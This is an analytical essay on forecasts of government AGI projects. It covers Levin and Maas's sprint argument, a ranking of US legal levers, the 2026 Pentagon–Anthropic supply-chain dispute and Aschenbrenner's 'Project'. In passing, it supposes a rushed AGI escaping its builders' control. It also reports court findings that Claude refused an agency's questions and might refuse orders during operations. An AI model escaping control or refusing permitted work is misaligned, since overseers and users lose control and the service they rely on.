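Poor management may have contributed to the failure, along with bad timing. Roland and Shiman call the management erratic and count at least eight attempts to impose a scheme on the programme. The budget was also only about $100 million a year, so we can't infer from the failure what Manhattan-scale spending would have achieved. But more money would probably not have rescued the expert systems, for much the same reason that it would not have produced an atomic bomb in 1935.

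The initiative's work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded its goals. By some accounts, a program for planning military transport was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the initiative had spent on AI.

This history complicates the sprint argument because it shows that officials can be badly wrong about how close machine intelligence is. But it also supports the argument, because a state acted on the belief that machine intelligence was close, partly out of fear of a rival. Strategic Computing comes close to being a government AGI project, since a state agency chose the goal and paid for the work, although people who worked on it disagreed about what the goal was.

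### How decisive the prize would be

Levin and Maas thought the first state with AGI might dominate the world. It would gain economic, scientific and military advantages, and its AI might then very quickly improve itself far beyond human ability.

Zwetsloot and colleagues had warned against treating AI as a zero-sum contest between countries. They doubted that China's large stock of data would have the geopolitical effects people feared. Data about Chinese consumers helps a company predict which news stories they will read, but it is not obviously useful for changing the military balance. They also thought that returning to a Cold War mindset could make a country less safe, for example by leading it to deploy accident-prone weapons too early.

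The argument about data is weaker for AGI, which by definition is not limited to one kind of task. The argument about accidents is at least as strong. If a rushed AGI is dangerous to the state that builds it, winning the race is worth less than it seems.

Halina and Martin instead compared AGI to the electrical grid. Private companies started the grid, it spread piece by piece, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. It changed almost everything, but there was never a day when one country had electricity and therefore controlled the others. On this view, reaching AGI a year before other countries might be worth a lot of money without being decisive.

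People still make these objections. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes the idea of a single finish line and a single victor, and the essays in Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) criticize the arms-race metaphor on several grounds. But these objections are mostly about how governments ought to think, and the sprint argument depends on what they actually believe. The same Foreign Affairs article says the Trump administration's July 2025 AI action plan promises overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country achieves dominance in AI. This is close to what Levin and Maas expected states to believe, except that "dominance in AI" can mean selling the most chips and models, which doesn't require AGI.

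### What a sprint would cost

Levin and Maas took their estimate of the cost from Stine's figure for the Manhattan Project's peak, 0.4 percent of US GDP, which Apollo also reached. In 2020 the same share came to something like $80 billion a year. They compared this with other large projects:

| Project | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory | Under $33 million |
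| Human Genome Project | $400 million |
| Large Hadron Collider, during construction | $475 million |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | Just under $2 billion |
| International Space Station | $11 billion to $15 billion |
| F-35 fighter aircraft | $16 billion |
| A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo | $80 billion |

AI research cost far less than most of these. The computing power used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $12 million, so $80 billion would have paid for more than 6,000 such training runs. Levin and Maas defined a sprint very roughly as a project with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones, and thought this would be effectively beyond the private sector.

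The $80 billion figure depends heavily on the method used to convert past spending into today's money. It is based on share of GDP, so it reflects how much of its income the country was willing to commit. Adjusted only for inflation, the whole Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion, according to Halina and Martin, which is less than five months of spending at $80 billion a year. Several of the technology companies that Levin and Maas listed could have afforded $30 billion over a few years, even in 2020. Neither figure is an estimate of the cost of building AGI.

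Private spending on data centers and chips has passed $80 billion a year, so the claim that companies could not pay was wrong even at the higher figure. Halina and Martin, on the other side of the debate, had made a similar mistake. They thought only a wealthy state could concentrate so much money on one technical project, and probably only in wartime. They also thought AI might attract worldwide investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project over several decades.

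This is probably the most serious problem for the argument. A state that wants AGI has to pay for the last stage of the work only if companies can't afford it. Otherwise, the state can wait for them to finish and buy the result. It might still want to take charge for other reasons, such as security, but those reasons call for different measures.

A state that wanted to pay wouldn't have to approve the full amount at the start. When Vannevar Bush, who directed US wartime research, got President Roosevelt's approval for an expanded bomb programme, he guessed it would cost $400 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It cost about five times as much.

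### Who starts first

Levin and Maas describe the choice facing states on the runway as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. They don't give payoffs, so the numbers in this table are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B sprints |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
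| **A sprints** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by sprinting and 3 by holding back. If B sprints, A gets 2 by sprinting and 1 by holding back. So A should sprint whatever it expects B to do, and B should reason in the same way. Both then get 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. Two states could therefore end up in an all-out race even if neither had wanted AGI for aggressive purposes.

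In a strict prisoner's dilemma, however, fear isn't necessary, because A would sprint even if it knew that B would not. Levin and Maas also say that a state may think "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side" and start early to avoid being beaten. This second reason matters most when a state would prefer mutual restraint if it could count on the other side to hold back.

Suppose instead that sprinting alone is worth 2.5 rather than 4, perhaps because a rushed AGI might escape its builders' control. A now does best by doing whatever B does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will hold back, then holding back is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, and sprinting is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds, so a state could sprint even if it thought its rival would probably hold back. Inspections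 or other ways of building trust might stop this race. In the first table, they could do so only if they also led to penalties for sprinting.

The "one-off" part is doubtful too. A sprint takes years, and each side can watch the other and respond. Levin and Maas believed that neither the US nor China had begun a sprint, partly because they thought a secret one would have caused persistent rumours. Yet they also feared that an authoritarian state might sprint in secret and win, which is less likely if rumours would reveal the sprint.

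States have often feared rivals who were further behind than they seemed. Halina and Martin note that the German bomb project, which gave the Manhattan Project its urgency, was nowhere near a working weapon when the war ended. According to Roland and Shiman, some supporters of Strategic Computing thought Japan's Fifth Generation programme had been heading in the wrong direction even before the United States responded to it. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that China's $150 billion semiconductor fund, which other analysts had cited as a sign of Chinese strength, had invested only $12 billion since 2014. Samsung had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

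These are good reasons for a government to check its intelligence before it joins a race, but a poor basis for predicting that it will stay out, because the United States started programmes in response to Germany and Japan.

The race that developed also includes companies, which Levin and Maas left out of their dilemma. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and one between two superpowers. A government that fears losing to its rival may be content to let its companies compete on its behalf, as long as they seem to be ahead.

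### The six signals in 2026

Levin and Maas proposed six kinds of evidence that could help outsiders judge whether the field had reached the runway, and some have appeared.

The clearest is what they called capital intensiveness, meaning that progress depends more on things money can reliably buy, such as computing power, than on new ideas. The growth from the $12 million spent training GPT-3 to today's spending on data centers strongly supports this. Good researchers are still scarce, but developers have found a use for far more hardware than anyone was buying for AI in 2020.

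A second signal is a known "production function", a formula for how much AI performance improves with more computing power, data or training time. This signal has partly appeared. OpenAI researchers published such formulas for language models, known as scaling laws, in early 2020, and DeepMind researchers revised them in 2022, finding that developers should train a model of a given size on much more data. But these formulas estimate how well a model will predict the next piece of text, and no formula predicts how much spending would produce AGI.

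Developers now also get fast feedback in some areas. A computer can quickly run code or check a formal proof, so they can try many approaches and keep what works. Testing whether an AI system can manage a company or carry out a year of laboratory research takes much longer, and AGI would have to do these things too.

There is no agreed public list of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce AGI, and researchers still disagree about whether today's methods are enough. The evidence on parallelism, meaning several independent ways around each obstacle, is mixed at best. Many companies are working at once, but the leading ones use broadly similar methods, so a basic flaw in those methods could stop them all. The Manhattan Project pursued both uranium and plutonium to avoid this kind of risk. Developers may have better plans that they keep secret.

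The last signal is the behaviour of companies and governments, which may know things that outsiders don't. Levin and Maas wrote that a lab that suddenly attracted vastly more money had probably found productive ways to spend it. By that standard, the companies' funding is now a strong signal, though weaker than it would have been in 2020, because they can sell today's models and might invest heavily in them without expecting AGI soon.

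Levin and Maas suggested watching governments for an abrupt turn toward nationalism in AI policy, or for opaque funding of new partnerships with companies. US policy has become more nationalistic. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration came to believe it was in a race to AGI and tried to slow China's progress by restricting its access to chips. President Trump signed an order on sustaining "America's global AI dominance" soon after returning to office in 2025.

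But some of what followed is odd for a government preparing to sprint. *The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A government that planned to build AGI itself would presumably want to keep as many of those chips as possible. The policy makes more sense if winning means that other countries use American technology.

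It is also unclear how much the US government knew beyond what the companies had told it. According to Transformer, technology leaders and investors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, were among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Babic and Wong (2026) note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that export controls are essential if the United States is to win. These people may be right about how close AGI is, but if officials got the idea from them, the change in US policy is mostly further evidence of what the industry believes and adds little to what the industry's own spending already shows.

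## The 2021 ranking of legal powers over AI developers

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) ranked ten of the US government's existing legal powers by how likely the government was to use each one on AI for explicit national security purposes. A government that wanted more control over AI would have to start with the laws it already had. The paper was written for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, two years after Jade Leung's thesis predicted export controls.

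They use "policy lever" to mean a legal power that a government can use to steer, support or restrict AI developers. They listed the levers they knew from earlier research, asked experts on the law of strategic technologies to suggest more, and relied on public sources and expert comment for the rest. They did not search systematically, and they called their inferences about AI "necessarily somewhat subjective". They stated likelihoods in phrases such as "further use likely", so nobody can score them precisely.

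The 2021 ranking also covers only existing law, leaving out new statutes that Congress could pass and the much stronger powers a president has in a war or crisis. This is a big omission when considering a government AGI project, because total nationalization would probably need one or the other. Even if the forceful legal powers all deserve their low places in the ranking, the government might still take over the whole industry in an emergency.

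### Ten levers in order

| | Lever | What the government does | Likelihood of use on AI, as judged in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal research funding | Pays for research and development | Already in use; further use likely |
| 2 | Foreign investment restrictions | Limits foreign stakes in US companies | Already in use; further use likely |
| 3 | Export controls | Limits which technologies companies can send abroad | Already in use; further use likely |
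| 4 | Visa vetting | Refuses visas to some foreign students and workers | In limited use; further use plausible |
| 5 | Expanded visa pathways | Admits more foreign AI workers | Major reforms unlikely; smaller changes depend on politics |
| 6 | Secrecy orders | Forbids inventors to disclose what is in a patent application | Perhaps in use in isolated cases; extensive use highly unlikely outside a crisis |
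| 7 | Prepublication screening | Reviews papers that researchers submit voluntarily | Unlikely without a substantial rise in national security concerns |
| 8 | Defense Production Act (DPA) | Requires companies to supply goods and services for national defense | Unlikely without a substantial rise in national security concerns |
| 9 | Antitrust enforcement | Sues powerful companies, threatens to, or holds back | Unlikely where national security is the direct motive |
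| 10 | "Born secret" classification | Makes a whole subject secret, whoever does the research | Very unlikely without a substantial rise in national security concerns |

The "born secret" rule, from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, classifies information relevant to making nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if private researchers produced it with private money. Fischer and colleagues included the rule mainly to show how far the US government had once gone. Nuclear research was already secret and government-funded when Congress passed the act, whereas in 2021 companies were paying for most of the leading AI research. Fischer and colleagues expected researchers to challenge a similar rule for AI under the First Amendment.

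Cryptography offers a milder precedent for prepublication screening. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency complained that published papers were endangering the agency's work, and a study group then designed a system that let authors submit manuscripts to the agency for review. The agency requested few changes. Fischer and colleagues doubted that this would work for AI, because the field was much larger and researchers posted their findings online almost immediately. Secrecy orders have a similar weakness, since they apply to patent applications and not to papers that are already online.

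Much of this reasoning relied on AI research being open, which was largely true in 2021 but is largely untrue of frontier developers now. Their secrecy makes government screening less necessary in one way, but it also leaves a government worried about their models with less published research to examine.

### Why the DPA came eighth

Congress passed the DPA because of the Korean War, and has since widened its definition of national defense to cover disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. The government used it in the Covid pandemic. Three parts matter here:

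- **Title I** lets the president require companies to accept contracts and give them priority.
- **Title III** lets him pay companies to expand production, through loans or purchase commitments, for example.
- **Title VII** contains various other powers, including one to set up a reserve of executives who can join the government in an emergency.

Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine why or how the government would use Titles I and III on AI software. The government uses them mainly when it needs more of something, such as ventilators, and software is easy to copy. The titles seemed better suited to hardware. The government could put its order first if the military needed a special chip that no company wanted to make, or it could claim priority on a private data center.

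The executive reserve looked no more promising. Researchers would have to apply to join, and many leading researchers disliked working for the military. Even at the height of the Cold War, the reserve had been underfunded and badly run.

### Antitrust and unrelated favours

Antitrust came ninth partly because of historical work by Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the report. His 2020 paper *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* examined twelve US antitrust cases, beginning in 1916, in which national security had influenced the outcome.

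He wanted to know, among other things, whether the government had used antitrust law to get something unrelated to the violation. He gives the example of a company that sells guns and butter and wants to merge with another butter company. If the government allows the merger only in return for cheaper guns, it is using antitrust law indirectly. If the merger is with another gun company, the same demand is direct, because the merger affects the price of guns.

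Most national security involvement in his cases was not of the butter kind. In 1940, for example, the government took action against a cartel in which the American company Bausch & Lomb and the German company Carl Zeiss had divided the market for military optical instruments. The settlement left Bausch & Lomb with the patents. Dividing a market is a standard antitrust offence, so the government had both economic and military reasons to act.

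O'Keefe found only one case in which the government had actively used antitrust for an unrelated security purpose. The government began to prosecute the United Fruit Company for economic reasons, then stopped for foreign policy reasons. It resumed the case in 1953 because it now wanted to look unfriendly to the company, which was important in Guatemala. O'Keefe also found that when security and economic concerns conflicted, economic concerns had come to matter more over time, and that presidents often had to decide between them.

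Twelve cases is a small sample, as he says, and officials may not have left records of their more sensitive motives. He thought more frequent indirect use would be worrying, partly because it might pressure companies to give up stated values such as pacifism. Anthropic was in a similar situation in 2026, though the Pentagon used a different law.

### The levers already in use

The first three forecasts were right, but they were also the easiest, since each one extended an existing trend.

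Export controls grew far more than the phrase "further use likely" suggests. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered a chip only if its computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips were both high enough. Nvidia reduced the data speed of its chips and sold the modified versions to China. In October 2023 the department dropped the speed test and used performance and performance per unit of chip area instead, which brought the modified chips under the controls. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Chinese company can't avoid them simply by ordering from Taiwan.

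In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended export licensing to most of the world and to the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The government has used export controls heavily, but not always to keep technology away from a rival.

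In 2021 Fischer and colleagues wrote that the Commerce Department had so far added controls on very few emerging technologies, and that more might or might not follow. That forecast would have fit either a slightly longer list of restricted items or an attempt to cut China off from the best AI chips.

Federal funding increased too. In 2022 Congress approved about $53 billion for chipmaking and chip research, and the government later converted some of it into a stake in Intel. Fischer and colleagues had counted defense contracts for AI under this lever, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several frontier developers. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funds, and to give less where the rules might make the money less effective. The 2021 report did not discuss using funding for this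 purpose.

Restrictions on foreign investment in American companies, the power included in the ranking, also tightened. The most notable new measure, however, was President Biden's 2023 order limiting American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies.

The visa forecasts were fairly accurate. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, though Trump later said he would welcome hundreds of thousands of Chinese students. There was no major reform to attract foreign AI workers, and in September 2025 the administration put a $100,000 fee on new applications for the main skilled-worker visa.

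Nobody outside the government can check the forecast about secrecy orders, because any orders on AI patents would be secret. Congress has not passed a "born secret" law for AI, and there is no general screening of AI papers, although the June 2026 executive order includes a similar voluntary route for new models.

Antitrust is harder to judge. The cases against Google and Amazon were ordinary competition cases, but there are signs that the government held back on enforcement for strategic reasons, which Fischer and colleagues had mentioned as one way to use antitrust power. The 2025 action plan called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations from the previous administration, in case they placed too heavy a burden on AI. That year the Justice Department also settled its case against a merger between the network equipment makers HPE and Juniper. An opinion piece in The Washington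 Times (2025) said that US intelligence agencies had urged the department to support the merger because the companies needed scale to compete with China's Huawei. The piece favors the merger, so it is weak evidence of why the department settled. If it is right, the settlement was a direct use of antitrust power in O'Keefe's sense, because the security benefit came from the merger itself.

### The DPA as a reporting law

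The government first used the DPA on frontier developers in October 2023, to collect information from them. President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company had to report its training plans, who held the model weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

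The order also required reports from owners of very large computing clusters, with the threshold set at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the government could expect reports on the clusters capable of such a training run as well as on the run itself.

The legal basis was a power in Title VII to collect information about the industries that national defense relies on. Fischer and colleagues had not considered this power for AI. They discussed Title VII in relation to foreign investment and the reserve of executives. Their summary of which levers served which goals listed only federal research funding as a way for the government to gain insight into AI research. The government ended up first using the DPA for that purpose.

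Critics said that the order stretched a law about industrial production. Its supporters could answer that the government can't plan for national defense without knowing what the relevant companies are making. A company had to report a training run but did not need permission for it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished that rule. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

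### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The second attempt to use the DPA was much more forceful. By early 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's model, Claude, under a $200 million pilot programme, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon gives Anthropic ultimatum on AI technology* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier decide which military uses were acceptable.

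On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday evening to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened either to cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the DPA to make Anthropic adapt its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) instead described the DPA threat as a plan to use the software without the company's agreement.

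The difference between these two accounts matters because Anthropic restricts the use of Claude both through its contracts and by training the model to refuse certain requests. The government might override the contractual restrictions by ordering the company to supply Claude on other terms, but to remove the trained refusals it would have to make Anthropic's engineers retrain the model.

Title I would have been the natural basis for either order. It covers services as well as goods, and it defines national defense broadly, so the government had an argument. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or if it doesn't sell the item. Anthropic could have tried both arguments, since its terms included the usage limits and it did not sell an unrestricted Claude. No court has ruled on this because Hegseth never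 invoked the act.

Amodei refused to give way. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also told military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The article says the government had historically reserved the supply chain risk label for foreign adversaries.

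The Pentagon based its formal decision of March 3 on a section of Title 10, the part of US law that covers the armed forces, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully.

The California case concerned Title 10. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about security, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The military was then still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

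Lin made her decision permanent on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to its models after the military installed them, but Lin found that it had no such access. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also thought the DPA threat undermined the government's case, because Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic's product as essential to national security days before he called the company a danger to it.

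The two threats were compatible as negotiating tactics, since either would make refusing more damaging for Anthropic. They are hard to reconcile only when read as descriptions of the company, which is how Lin had to read them.

The Pentagon won the Washington case, which concerned FASCSA. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 that the designation was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the judges reached this result without rejecting Lin's. They accepted that Title 10 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but held that FASCSA requires only a risk. The government had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. A model that refused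 to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths, whatever its maker intended. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA required malice too.

The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

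In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed decisions that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

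### Did national security concerns rise enough?

Fischer and colleagues called use of the DPA "unlikely outside of substantial rise in national security concerns". Their forecast can be defended by saying that concerns did rise substantially, but only with evidence other than the use of the DPA itself. A government that uses the DPA is presumably worried about something, so if the use counted as evidence of the worry, no use could have proved the forecast wrong.

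A fairer test would look for a sign of concern that came before the DPA was involved and was unrelated to it. The chip controls imposed a year before the 2023 reporting duty are a good sign of this kind. The Commerce Department justified them by citing China's military use of AI, and they were far more drastic than anything in place in March 2021. They seem enough to say that the exception applied.

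The 2026 threat is harder to classify. Hegseth didn't carry it out, but Fischer and colleagues counted threats as a way of using antitrust, so the same standard should probably apply to the DPA. The military had more at stake than in 2021 because it was using Claude in combat operations, but the immediate cause of the threat was a disagreement over contract terms. Lin found that the government's stated fear of sabotage was not genuine, while the D.C. Circuit found it reasonable to fear that Claude would refuse an order. Both were judging the supply chain label, so neither finding settles what motivated the DPA threat.

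The 2023 case does not refute the ranking, and the 2026 case is at most weak evidence against it. The reasoning behind the ranking held up less well. Fischer and colleagues thought of the DPA as a way for the government to get more of a product in short supply, but neither case involved a shortage. In 2023 the government wanted to know what the companies were building, and in 2026 it wanted to decide how the military could use a model it already had.

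The list of ten also left out the power that the Pentagon used. Both supply chain laws were in force in 2021, so they fell within the report's scope. Fischer and colleagues came closest when they suggested that later researchers study government purchasing power and federal contract requirements. Designating a company a supply chain risk is a strange tool for a state that wants to run AI development, because it distances the developer from the government. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude and make its contractors do the same, but Anthropic still decided how to train it.

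## The 2024 essays that predicted a government Project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by bringing the leading developers together. The Pentagon did roughly the opposite to Anthropic in 2026. Aschenbrenner expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In 2020, Levin and Maas had thought a state sprint to build AGI plausible, but neither they nor the other early writers gave a date for such a project.

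Aschenbrenner was mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, which he thought would follow soon after AGI. He expected officials in Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, and the Project to start between late 2026 and 2028. He thought AI systems would then speed up AI research enormously, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030. He gave no probabilities, but he called the Project inevitable and said the open question was when it would start.

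### What the Project would look like

Aschenbrenner expected the Project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud companies, the AI developers and the government might form a joint venture, for example. The leading developers would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and allied democracies would join. He thought literal nationalization, with the military employing the researchers, was also possible.

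Aschenbrenner's proposal would be a government AGI project because the state would make the main decisions and AGI would be the goal. It most resembles a state programme run by contractors, although he left open who would own the models. He noted that it would leave more in private hands than nuclear weapons work does. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished weapon.

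The forecast is hard to refute because a few large defense contracts and a new oversight office might count as "some form" of the Project. The merger, the secure site and the money from Congress are better tests, because ordinary growth in government involvement would not produce all three. If none of them has happened by the end of 2028, it would be reasonable to call the forecast wrong.

### What would set it off

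Aschenbrenner expected scientists, executives and officials to agree gradually that AGI was close, after which the government would act suddenly. He had seen a similar pattern with Covid in early 2020. In late February, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP.

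His other example was the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. British scientists concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months. The full effort began only in December.

In his view, the moment could come sooner if an AI system helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical infrastructure by itself, if China started a large AGI programme, or if Americans discovered that Chinese spies had penetrated the leading AI companies.

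In both of his historical examples, the government eventually acted on a huge scale, so they can't show how often it does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought governments would probably see advanced AI as a long-term challenge like climate change. US governments have repeatedly said that they won't borrow trillions to pay for clean energy. Covid is also an imperfect precedent for a state takeover of research, because most of the emergency money went to households and businesses, and the government got its vaccines largely by paying private companies to develop and make them.

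### Why he thought companies couldn't do it

Aschenbrenner thought the need to prevent theft might be enough by itself to justify a government project. A model's weights are a file, so a spy who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could protect such a file from a determined Chinese intelligence service. Protecting it would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, rooms built for classified work and physical defenses around the data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national project, claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab already, though outsiders have no good way to check this.

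He also thought the military stakes were too high to leave superintelligence to a private company, because it could make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and a lead of a few months might decide a war.

His third reason was the chain of command. He thought the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long limited the government's own power. He wrote that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

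Aschenbrenner also argued for a government project on safety grounds. Someone might have to decide whether ambiguous safety tests justified delaying a training run by three months, just as intelligence reports came in that China had stolen the current model. He thought regulation was too slow for such decisions and that competing companies would struggle to give up part of their lead to be cautious. He was not confident that a government project would decide well either, but he preferred it to leaving the decision to start-ups.

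These arguments support a large role for the state, but most of them don't require a single merged project. The government could guard several companies' data centers, and it already buys weapons from competing suppliers. The main exception is the argument about giving up a lead, since one developer can slow down more easily than five can agree to.

### What he predicted and what he wanted

Aschenbrenner said that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive". He also called the Project the only sane option available. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes him as someone who "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, which seems fair. His claims divide roughly as follows:

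- **Predicted:** the government will lead the development of superintelligence, the main developers will merge, and Congress will pay for much of the hardware.
- **Endorsed:** the government should start a couple of years before the crisis, bring in democratic allies, offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits, and have the Senate confirm the key officials.
- **Left open:** whether the government will run the Project competently, and how to design its checks and balances.

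Aschenbrenner supported the prediction mostly with reasons why the Project would be necessary. Those reasons help predict what the government will do only if officials come to accept them and can act on them in time. He was sure that people in Washington would agree with him once the military importance of superintelligence was clear. His most direct evidence that people find the idea convincing is that most of his friends in San Francisco thought it obvious once they had considered it, which is weak evidence of how the Pentagon or Congress would respond.

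The forecast may also have influenced later calls for a project. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea to a wider public. The essay appeared five months before the congressional commission made its recommendation.

### How his premises differ from those of 2020

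Aschenbrenner shared three of the five premises that Levin and Maas had used. He thought that AGI was mainly a matter of scaling up known methods, that the first country to build it could gain a decisive advantage, and that states would notice in time to act, though he was more specific about how late they would notice.

Aschenbrenner disagreed with the premise that companies couldn't afford the work. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his expectation that big technology companies will each invest "many hundreds of billions" of dollars. He also expected Congress to help pay for the largest clusters, but his argument doesn't depend on that. The growth of private spending therefore weakens his forecast much less than it weakens the 2020 argument.

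In the 2020 argument, each state fears that its rival will start its own crash programme. Aschenbrenner also expected a large Chinese effort, but he worried more that China would steal the American models. If so, spending more wouldn't protect an American lead, because a faster programme would only give China a better model to steal. The government would have to secure the research, and he thought this would put it in control of the work.

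His forecast therefore depends on whether the government could secure private companies without running them, a question that Levin and Maas barely needed to consider. If it could, it would not need a Project to address his strongest reason for one.

### Control one measure at a time

Writing about soft nationalization later in 2024, Cheng and Katzke expected the government to respond to each new security concern with whatever measures were enough to deal with it, and to nationalize the industry only as a last resort. They singled out Aschenbrenner's forecast and called talk of a new Manhattan Project unrealistic.

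They pointed out that frontier AI had already attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and employed tens of thousands of people. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion. Taking over only the AI labs inside these companies would be easier, but the labs were closely tied to the rest of the business. American politicians also tended to credit private competition for the United States' lead.

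Cheng and Katzke described thirteen groups of measures, ranging from mild to severe. For example, the government could begin by asking companies to report how many chips they own. It could then limit how much computing power any one project may use, have a central body allocate computing power, and finally take ownership of the largest clusters. It could also buy a minority stake in a developer, obtain a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions, or buy the whole company.

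They illustrated their model with three invented scenarios. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of AI researchers, and the US government restricts where the rest can travel. In 2029, intelligence suggests that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones, so the US government makes AI developers work on military AI and puts its own people on their boards. In 2035, a biotechnology start-up's AI proves able to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups, and the government buys the company and bans private research of that kind. Even in this last case, the government takes over only one start-up, mainly to stop something dangerous from spreading, and doesn't set out to build AGI.

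### How far apart the two forecasts are

Some of this disagreement comes from a misreading. Cheng and Katzke described Aschenbrenner as predicting that the government would nationalize all frontier AI research, but he had said it might use contracts or a joint venture. Neither would require the government to buy Nvidia, so the company's price is not an obstacle.

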